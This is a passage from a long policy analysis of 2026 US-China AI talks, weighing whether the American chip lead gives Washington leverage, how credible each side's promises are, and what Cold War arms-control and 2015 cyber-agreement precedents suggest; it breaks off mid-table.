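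China could still be behind and want common rules, since they would restrain the leader more. Xi also risks very little by asking for rules that Trump has promised to reject. China's response to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown is a slightly better test. A government frightened by the American lead might have welcomed at least the part that would have held back American companies, but ABC News reported that the foreign ministry condemned his essay and Global Times compared it to a Cold War playbook. Amodei also wanted to keep the chip controls, though, which gave Beijing reason to object no matter how worried it was about falling behind.

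### Is it about the chips?

China has asked the United States to loosen its chip controls. In Geneva in 2024, its delegation complained about American restrictions, and Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he came to Washington in September 2026.

Yet China has kept talking about AI even though chip controls, its main grievance, are not on the agenda. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides left them out of the AI talks in New York. Beijing could have refused the dialogue over this, but within days it agreed to both the dialogue and the incident channel. Before the Beijing summit, the Fudan researchers had predicted that the dialogue would turn towards trade and export controls because trade officials were running it, but on the public record it has not.

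China also blocked most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Besides the wish for self-sufficiency, the Fudan researchers cited fears that the American testing requirement could lead to tampering and hidden backdoors. They also wrote that paying the American government a share of the price would have meant accepting its authority over the supply chain, and that China was unlikely to take "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

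So the hope of relief from chip controls is a poor explanation for why China attends AI talks. It may greatly affect what China does next, because a government can attend meetings without asking for anything in return and still demand concessions before it takes harder steps. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether each side is sincere about AI talks. A Chinese negotiator who shares that view would concede little on safety while the chip controls remain.

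### Attending is not conceding

Attending talks is weak evidence that the other side has leverage when a country gets recognition, information and a smoother summit by attending. What China has accepted since the talks began is a better test of US leverage.

The United States can claim modest gains on format and agenda. The talks are bilateral, although China prefers the United Nations, and they exclude chips. Washington also proposed the incident channel, which Beijing accepted within a week. That speed suggests that China gave up little by agreeing, or wanted the channel anyway. Under Fearon's theory, a hard fight over details would be a sign of a binding promise, and none is publicly known.

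Bessent had hoped for much more. In May he said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "then roll those out to the world". The September texts adopt no American practices and do not mention American values, and the Chinese text does not even use the American name for the technology. Washington also wanted to raise the copying of American models by Chinese companies. China has admitted nothing and announced no limit on open-weight releases. Before the talks, Beijing had set out its own conditions through a commentary account run by a state broadcaster. According to Khalid, these conditions concerned procedure and included joint definitions of the terms. A government that felt it was negotiating from weakness would be less likely to start by setting conditions.

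According to Fudan University's summary, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations also think the US lead brings China to AI talks, but they believe China wants to delay the separation of the two countries' technology industries and buy time to catch up. One of them, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, would hold the talks but tighten export controls at the same time. If they are right, Bessent has correctly identified why China attends, but the lead still gives the United States no leverage, because China gets what it wants as long as the talks continue. The November rule on remote access is some evidence against their view, since the talks did not delay it.

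### How Chinese officials and scholars answer

Chinese officials objected to this kind of argument long before Bessent made it. In March 2021, at the Biden administration's first high-level meeting with China, in Anchorage, Alaska, the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi told the Americans in front of the cameras that they were not qualified to speak to China "from a position of strength", a phrase Biden's officials had been using for weeks. Yang was refusing to let American strength set the terms of a conversation, though he was not disputing that the United States was stronger in various ways.

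Chinese officials have since mostly ignored the US lead in their replies and given other reasons for talking. Guo speaks of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because there was "a growing need" for cooperation.

The Chinese press has been ruder. The news site Guancha (观察者网) reported the June speech under a headline that accused Bessent of spouting nonsense, and wrote that he "boasted" about the American lead. But *美财长大放厥词* (2026), the Guancha article, rebuts his claim only by repeating what Guo had said in May. When Bessent threatened sanctions over copied models in July, Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that such remarks showed American anxiety about China's rise.

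The Fudan researchers took Bessent's claim more seriously and concluded that the size of the US lead depends on the field. They read the Stanford data as showing China ahead in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure, while private investment in AI is 23 times larger in the United States. They suspect that Washington worries less about a Chinese OpenAI than about China being first to use AI across its economy. Their argument about the size of the lead is sensible, but it does not address Beijing's motive for talking, since even a small lead could worry Beijing. They address motive separately, saying that dangers such as attacks on banks and power grids give both countries a security interest in cooperating.

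None of these statements can settle the matter, because a government that was talking out of fear of falling behind would be unlikely to admit it. Bessent, who runs the talks, has an equally good reason to say that the US lead brought China to them, because that claim helps him defend the talks.

His boast may also have made his job harder. Once an American minister has said publicly that China talks because it is behind, any Chinese concession looks like an admission that he was right, and Chinese officials have to explain it at home. In his New York speech in November, he spoke instead of shared risks and of the need to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. The reported passages do not repeat his claim about why China talks. He may have changed his mind, but he was more likely being careful because he had a summit the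 following week.

### Evidence that would decide it

The best evidence would be what Chinese leaders tell each other, and that may stay secret for decades. Several things that could happen much sooner would help to separate the explanations:

- **China draws level in models.** If Beijing then loses interest in the dialogue while relations stay good, Bessent was right. If it carries on, he was wrong about the cause. With the gap in models already so small, this may not take long to find out.
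- **Relations break down over something else,** such as Taiwan or the end of the trade truce in January. If China keeps the incident channel open through the quarrel, it must value the channel for protection against accidents. If it suspends the channel, as it did the climate talks in 2022, then AI is one more subject that depends on the general mood.
- **Washington offers chips for a specific safety measure.** A Chinese counter-offer would show that relief can buy cooperation. A flat refusal would suggest that self-sufficiency comes first, at least for the kind of chips on offer.
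- **A Chinese model causes a serious accident abroad.** Receiving American warnings costs Beijing nothing. If it reported a failure of its own, promptly and with enough detail for American engineers to act on, that would be much stronger evidence of concern about shared dangers than anything it has agreed to so far.

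## Can either government make threats and promises the other believes?

Offering China chips in exchange for an AI safety measure would be a good test of what it wants, but only if Beijing believed Washington could deliver them. By December 2026 that was hard to believe, because Congress and much of Trump's cabinet had turned against the sales. Their opposition made the US threat to withhold its best chips more credible, but made any promise to sell them less credible. Xi faces far fewer obstacles at home, but China has an uneven record of keeping promises, and its worst failures involve the kind of promise that AI safety would require.

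### Negotiating abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator has to satisfy both the foreign government and the people at home who could block the result, such as legislators, ministries or companies. Putnam called the range of agreements those people would accept the government's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap.

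Opposition at home improves a negotiator's terms up to the point where it makes agreement impossible. Suppose China offers a fixed AI safety commitment and the two sides negotiate how many H200 chips a year it gets in return. China would accept no fewer than 100,000 and Trump would go up to 500,000, so they might settle on 300,000. If Congress would block anything above 200,000, they have to settle between 100,000 and 200,000. At 150,000, the United States gets the same commitment for half the chips. But if Congress's limit is 50,000, no deal is possible.

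Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it wants to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its promise approved at home. The other side loses either way, and it often can't tell which has happened.

A divided government can make a deal easier. Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. In each government, a faction already wanted what the other countries were asking for and used their pressure to win the argument. This works when the factions disagree about policy but accept whatever the leader decides. If ministers can delay or reverse the decision, the other government has reason to wait for the friendlier ministers to prevail.

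### Who controls the chips in Washington?

In November 2026, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick fell out publicly over Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. The basic chronology is undisputed, and *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) takes much of it from a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024 because it suspected that chips were going to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises in June. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). Commerce did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026.

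By then Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned. He resigned on 12 November over his affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. The board reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting, hours after Trump called for his return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump, citing the attorney general, said there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

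The most serious allegation against Megaspeed, still unproven, is The Information's report that the company and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's chips to China over two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness in their smuggling cases, not as their focus.

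The important question for the negotiations with China is why Commerce waited. Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). Unnamed sources said Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick had stalled each time, warning in November that acting would start a trade war (Caputo and Curi, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, 2026). Other sources said Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, which Commerce denied (Curi and Caputo, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, 2026).

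*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Trump, without confirming the details, said Lutnick might have delayed because acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China", and that he understood both sides. Lutnick's worry was reasonable. The last time Commerce greatly widened its blacklist, with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, China responded within ten days with its harshest rare-earth controls. But the president had now said publicly that fear of China's reaction could hold up American enforcement. Chinese officials may have already guessed this, since Commerce had gone more than a year without adding a company to the list, by Curi and Caputo's count.

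The Commerce Department also seems to have rushed to approve chip sales. Three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*) that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A House committee published licences for 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Officials granted the licences between December 2025 and May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted. The records do not show how many chips left the United States, or whether anyone rushed the approvals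 improperly.

Washington was poorly placed to bargain. In May, Bessent said he knew nothing about H200 approvals, and by the end of that month Commerce had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips without asking for anything on AI risk.

The scandal then shifted power within the administration. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on renting chips abroad, which Commerce had resisted for some time. That makes American threats more believable, because Washington went ahead only days before a summit, when it had good reason to avoid a quarrel. But the rule followed a domestic scandal, and many of its supporters were not trying to get anything from China, so a Chinese concession on AI safety would give them little reason to relax it.

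On 20 November, Trump also threatened "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but he gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials, EconoTimes reported. Because the American government has not yet defined the penalties, Beijing can hardly work out how to avoid them.

### Congress may take the decision away

Congress had been easier for Nvidia to handle a year earlier. In December 2025 lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, out of the annual defence bill. After the Huang affair, lawmakers of both parties backed a stricter package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

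On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the new defence bill, which includes three chip measures. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), will become law only if both chambers pass it and either Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, it overrode the veto within ten days.

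The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while the H200 would remain available case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). If it became law at the end of December, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028. China should depend most on foreign chips in 2027 and 2028, so the ban would cover most of the period when an offer of Blackwells would be worth the most. Beijing objected as early as July, when lawmakers first moved to add the three measures to the bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

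The midterm elections of 3 November make a softer line from Congress unlikely. Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress opens in January, a week before the trade truce runs out. Democratic senators had already pressed Trump over chip controls during Xi's visit in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, has said he is prepared to withhold the department's funding over Megaspeed, Mollman reported. Lutnick will testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, around the time Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami.

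Putnam's theory suggests that Trump could demand more from Beijing in return for chips, since Beijing can see that Congress won't let him offer many. He has not tried to, and his remarks about keeping relations friendly suggest that he sees Congress more as an obstacle to good relations than as a source of bargaining power.

### A president who rejects rules

Trump has also restricted what his negotiators can offer on AI. He rejected international control of AI at the UN two days after Bessent's team proposed incident alerts to China. That still allows a warning line, which the president can run without asking Congress. Trump's hostility to rules may also help Bessent refuse Chinese requests for stricter ones.

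An American promise to limit AI development is very hard for China to believe. Even a president who favoured limits could not bind his successor with a summit statement. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Chinese officials can also recall that Washington warned about Huawei's chips a day after the Geneva trade deal, and tightened its chip controls two weeks after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

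### How well has China kept its promises?

The best-known failure is the Phase One trade deal of January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, then at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought none of the extra $200 billion and less than 60% of the total it had committed to. The pandemic stopped tourism, and Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX, so China could not have met the whole target even if it had tried. It did make many of the rule changes in the deal, such as those on imports of American beef.

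| Promise | Who had to carry it out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018: control all fentanyl-type drugs | Drug regulators | China did so from May 2019, but traffickers switched to selling the ingredients |
| January 2020: buy an extra $200 billion | Thousands of importers, public and private | None of the extra |
| October 2025: suspend the new rare-earth rules | Commerce ministry, in one order | China suspended them and has extended the suspension |
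| October 2025: buy soybeans | Mostly state trading companies | On track in September 2026, according to Bessent |
| After Busan: restore the flow of rare earths, by Washington's account | Commerce ministry, licence by licence | Magnet shipments still about a fifth below earlier levels |

China has mostly kept promises that required only a single published order or purchases by state companies. It has done worse on promises that required a steady flow of goods over months. The rare-earth shortfall is stronger evidence about China's reliability than the 2020 shortfall in purchases, because importers can fail to buy for many reasons, whereas officials decide each export licence. However, the promise to restore rare-earth exports appears in American accounts but not in Chinese ones, so Beijing can deny having made it.

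On this record, China would probably keep a promise to issue a rule on AI. A promise to report AI incidents looks more like the rare-earth licences, because Chinese officials would have to decide each time whether to send a warning. If they sent none, Washington might never find out about the incident.

### Can Beijing speak for its AI companies?

Putnam observed that a dictatorship's diplomats find it harder than a democracy's to claim that domestic opposition prevents them from accepting a deal. Xi can't plausibly tell Trump that Alibaba would block an agreement. By the same reasoning, he should find it easier to make Chinese companies comply with it.

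Beijing's handling of the H200 is good evidence that he can. China's largest internet companies wanted the chips in large numbers, and Beijing kept most of the chips out anyway. Since August 2023, companies have also had to file many public chatbots with regulators and pass a security assessment before launching them in China. But those rules exempt research and internal systems that a company does not offer to the public, and dangerous capabilities could appear first in one of those systems.

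Companies also depart from official policy when it interferes with their work, as DeepSeek did when it went back to Nvidia's chips. If six Chinese companies did copy American models, as Washington alleges, Beijing may have tolerated the copying because it was useful rather than because it couldn't stop it.

Beijing could enforce a ban on publishing the weights of a particularly dangerous model, because anyone can see when weights are published. It would find it much harder to police what engineers do inside a company or through accounts abroad. If China promised to end distillation and the copying continued, Washington would have trouble telling whether Beijing was unable to stop it or unwilling to.

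### Which threats and promises are believable now?

| Threat or promise | Believable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US: keep Blackwell-class chips out of China | Very | Congress and most of the cabinet want this |
| US: impose tougher chip controls | Fairly | It has just done so, but Trump fears a rupture |
| US: license some H200s or rented compute | Fairly, in small amounts | Officials can approve these case by case |
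| US: sell Blackwells or advanced chipmaking machines | Hardly | Congress is moving to forbid the first and is unlikely to tolerate the second |
| US: warn China of a serious AI incident | Fairly | It proposed the channel, and no vote is necessary |
| China: slow rare-earth shipments | Very | It has done so repeatedly and can deny it |
| China: suspend the AI dialogue | Very | It has broken off climate and nuclear talks |
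| China: keep rare earths flowing | Hardly | Shipments have stayed low during the truce |
| China: stop the release of a dangerous open model | Able to, perhaps unwilling | Open models are central to its strategy |
| China: report its own AI incidents | Doubtful | Silence is hard to detect |

Both governments can threaten more convincingly than they can reassure. China's threat over rare earths is probably the strongest in the table, because Beijing could slow export licences tomorrow without announcing anything.

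Washington could still promise to relax chip controls in return for AI commitments, but only on a small scale. For example, once Beijing had named an office to run the incident channel and answered a test message, Washington could approve a few licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The operators need those licences by 17 February 2027. Each side would give up little at a time, so neither would have to trust the other far. Such a trade might get the channel working, but it would be much too small to secure a limit on AI development.

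For anything larger, the administration would need Congress. In the earlier example, the safety measure would do China 6 units of harm and the controls would do it 10. China would accept the measure because agreeing raised its chance of escaping the controls from 10% to 80%, a gain worth 7. If opposition in Congress halves both chances, agreeing is worth only 3.5 and China refuses. A law that kept the ban in place until the president certified that China had taken a specified safety measure could raise the chance of relief after agreement to 70%, say, and cut it to 2% after refusal. Agreeing would then be worth 6.8, enough for China to accept. As Faisal describes it, the ban in the defence bill instead runs for a minimum period, which China could not shorten by cooperating.

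A public condition could also provoke a refusal. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Xi would find it similarly awkward to accept American chips on terms Congress had written, especially after Bessent boasted that China talks because it is behind.

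## What happened when a technological lead was used as leverage before?

Jackson–Vanik used trade as the inducement, but American governments have also tried to bargain with technology that a rival lacked or feared. Of six well-known attempts, five with the Soviet Union and one with China, three ended in an agreement on the technology in question. General technological superiority does not explain any of the three agreements well. Threats that the other side could remove by agreeing have worked better.

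### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, though it had fewer than a dozen. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement before that happened.

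The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. An international authority would control atomic production and research everywhere, and its inspectors would look for secret work. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. In return, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system was working.

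The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out the controls separately. On 24 July he rejected Baruch's plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet position, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote at a time when the United States could count on a majority. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

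Historians disagree about whether a fairer plan would have worked. Baruch's terms required Moscow to accept inspection while the Americans still had their bombs, which gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and historians who have worked with Soviet records, such as David Holloway, doubt that he would have given it up on any terms. He expected the balance of power to shift in his favour within a few years, so he had little reason to sign while he was behind.

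The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to control the spread of nuclear weapons after the American monopoly had ended. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to an understanding the two governments reached between 1964 and 1966, which kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted this, regardless of which had more warheads.

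### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty, 1972

The United States began without a lead in ballistic missile defence. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow when President Lyndon Johnson proposed in 1967 that both countries give up such defences and freeze their nuclear forces. The Soviets refused. Johnson then planned an American system, which President Richard Nixon turned into Safeguard, a defence for missile and bomber bases.

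Washington offered to limit Safeguard, its missile defence system, if the Soviet Union stopped adding long-range missiles. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructed the bargaining from American archives. In April 1970 the American delegation suggested that each country defend only its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly agreed. Moscow then offered a separate agreement on defences. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, turned this down because he wanted to trade limits on defences for limits on Soviet missiles. In the spring of 1971 Moscow agreed to link the two.

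The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with up to 100 launchers per site. A five-year Interim Agreement signed with it capped long-range missile launchers but left the Soviet Union with more of them than the United States had.

Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that the US missile defence programme Safeguard brought about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The programme survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke the tie, so Soviet leaders may have expected Congress to cancel it without any Soviet concession. They were also worried about the cost of missile defence. Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon official who wants Washington to build up leverage over Russia and China, disagrees in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*. He points out that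 Moscow refused to discuss limits on missile defences in 1967 but signed a treaty less than five years later, after the Americans had begun building theirs.

The archives suggest each is partly right. Moscow wanted limits on missile defence by 1970, probably for reasons of its own, but an American missile defence programme gave it more to gain from them. Kissinger used that interest to get a cap on offensive missiles, which Moscow had not offered.

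### The multiple warheads that Washington kept

In the same negotiations, the United States chose not to trade its clear lead in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. The Americans began flight tests in 1968 and deployed their first MIRVs in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any.

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to offer a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. He warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency calculated that if the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of 400 heavy missiles, it could aim 3,200 warheads at American missile silos. Nixon forbade him to propose a comprehensive freeze. Congress wanted a ban too, so the White House proposed one in April 1970, but by Kieninger's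 account it chose terms that Moscow was sure to refuse.

| Proposal in 1970 | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each government proposed a MIRV ban that would have restricted the other side more. The American proposal would have stopped Soviet engineers from testing their first MIRVs while letting American factories keep producing a design that had nearly finished its tests. The Soviet proposal would have stopped American production while Soviet engineers caught up on testing.

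The 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs. Kissinger assured senators that June that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the Interim Agreement. The United States kept more warheads for the rest of the decade, but the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, on missiles that could carry more of them than American missiles. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could put the United States at a disadvantage. He spent much of the next two years seeking limits on MIRVs, which he had protected from limits in 1970, before the Soviet Union had them.

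Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban on MIRVs. American intelligence had seen early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969, and Soviet negotiators did not raise the subject that year. *Salt I* (1978), an evaluation of the agreements, nevertheless counts the failure to ban MIRVs while it was still possible among their main shortcomings. How much harm the failure did is also disputed. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet records, found that Soviet missiles threatened American silos less than Washington had feared.

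### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty, 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach targets across Europe. NATO had no comparable missile there. In December 1979 the alliance made what it called a dual-track decision to deploy almost 600 American missiles from 1983 and to negotiate until then.

In November 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Moscow offered partial reductions instead, then walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. The talks resumed in March 1985. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, both countries agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many.

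This looks like the best example of successful leverage, and American officials who took part told Cooper that it was. One called the deployments "absolutely essential". Woolf gives more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. She notes that the deployments had driven Moscow out of the talks before he became Soviet leader in March 1985. Cooper replies that Moscow had already agreed in January 1985 to return.

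Cooper's dates show that Gorbachev was not needed to restart the talks. But he made the large concessions later, between October 1986 and mid-1987. American missiles gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a ban, but it took a leader with other reasons for wanting one to accept it on nearly the original American terms. Participants also have an interest in believing their policy worked.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative at Reykjavik, 1986

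In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. The American lead was in technology that did not exist yet, so Soviet leaders had to judge what American laboratories might achieve.

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In exchange, he wanted the United States to confine its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan offered to delay deployment for ten years and later share the technology, but he refused to limit the research to laboratories. They discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons but left without an agreement.

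Many of SDI's supporters had never wanted to trade it away. Before an earlier Reagan–Gorbachev meeting, the Heritage Foundation argued that "no conceivable Soviet offer" of reductions could justify giving up or delaying the programme. Reagan saw it as a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and Moscow could not persuade him to give it up because he valued it more than anything Moscow was offering.

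In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI, the proposed US missile shield, as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Earlier that month the physicist Andrei Sakharov had argued publicly in Moscow that the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield cheaply and should stop making other agreements depend on limiting it. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range weapons, did not restrict SDI either, and the United States never built the shield.

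Cooper thinks fear of SDI helped bring the Soviets to the table, while Podvig is among those who doubt that it mattered much. Reykjavik partly supports both views. Gorbachev took the programme seriously enough to be willing to make very large concessions to restrict it, and an advocate of SDI could fairly say that Reagan got the reductions without giving anything up. But the treaties came later, after Gorbachev had become less afraid of the programme and decided that he could live with it.

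### The agreement on commercial cyber theft, 2015

The closest precedent involving China also concerned copying. For years the United States had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing American companies' secrets to benefit Chinese firms. The United States led in the technology at issue, but its leverage came from indictments and from China's dependence on the American economy.

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions against people who stole trade secrets through computer networks, and by September American newspapers reported that he might use them against Chinese companies just before Xi's state visit. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for urgent talks. On 25 September both presidents promised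 that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Washington withheld the sanctions, and the two countries set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

The security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who believed that China was keeping its word.

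But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the promise itself cannot explain most of the fall. American pressure could still have contributed, since the indictments came in May 2014. FireEye also credits public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Some of the groups had been attacking Chinese companies too, and The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* suggests that they may have been building centres of power outside Xi's control, which would have given him reason to rein them in whatever Obama did.

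The figures cover only what FireEye could see, mostly in its customers' networks, so hacking that became harder to detect could look like a decline. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the spring of 2016, three of them got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye saw no theft there. The promise was also easy to get around. Navigation software, for example, has military as well as commercial uses, so a government could call stealing it ordinary espionage. Chinese agencies could also use contractors, whose links to the state are hard to prove, according to an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*.

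Evidence of renewed theft soon followed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security and that the campaign broke the agreement. China denied this. The United States had by then imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, so Beijing had less reason to keep a promise it had made to avoid economic punishment.

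The 2026 dispute over distillation was similar, with accusations and threats of sanctions before a visit by Xi, but it produced no promise. China can now respond to sanctions by slowing rare-earth exports, so carrying out a threat would hurt the United States more than it would have under Obama.

### Why bargaining chips tend to be kept

A bargaining chip is a weapon or programme that a government pursues at least partly to trade it away. The phrase became common during the arms talks of the 1970s, as did the criticism that governments end up keeping the weapons. *Salt I* cites an early scholarly study of the tactic, Bresler and Gray's *The bargaining chip and SALT* (1977), and concludes that pursuing such chips can impede arms control and add to the competition.

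In the early 1980s, an American who had taken part in negotiations with Moscow wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* that supporters had at some point called almost every strategic weapon of the previous decade a bargaining chip. By this account, the United States had deployed all of them in quantity except missile defences. Nixon's administration wanted the Trident submarines, which are still in service, partly as a bargaining chip, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*.

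Potter (1977) found that supporters of MIRVs justified them over time as a cheap way to cover more Soviet targets, a safeguard against Soviet missile defences, a tool in the domestic debate over American missile defences, and a bargaining chip. When a programme serves that many purposes, some of its supporters will object to giving it up for any single concession.

US missile defence was easier to trade away because half the Senate did not want it. However, Moscow would concede more for a programme it expected Washington to complete, and the political support needed to complete a programme is also enough to block a trade.

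One exception to this criticism is the INF Treaty, under which the United States destroyed its intermediate-range missiles only a few years after deploying them. Cooper adds that START led the United States to cancel a small mobile missile and a plan to put the heavy MX missile on trains. Woolf answers that nobody had planned to trade the MX itself and that START did not limit it.

Chip export controls have one advantage over weapons because Washington does not have to build anything to impose them. But they have gained committed supporters in Congress, just as the weapons did.

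### The six cases compared

| Case | American lead | Washington's demand | Washington's offer | Result | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only country with the bomb | International control and inspection, no veto on punishment | To give up its bombs at the end | Soviet refusal, Soviet bomb in 1949 | Would Stalin have accepted any plan? |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | None at first in missile defence | A cap on Soviet missiles | Limits on Safeguard | Treaty, plus a five-year cap | Did Moscow want limits anyway? |
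| MIRVs, 1969–72 | Four or five years | A ban with inspections, on terms it expected Moscow to refuse | To stop testing and deploying, but not producing | No limits, Soviet MIRVs from 1974 | Was a ban possible? |
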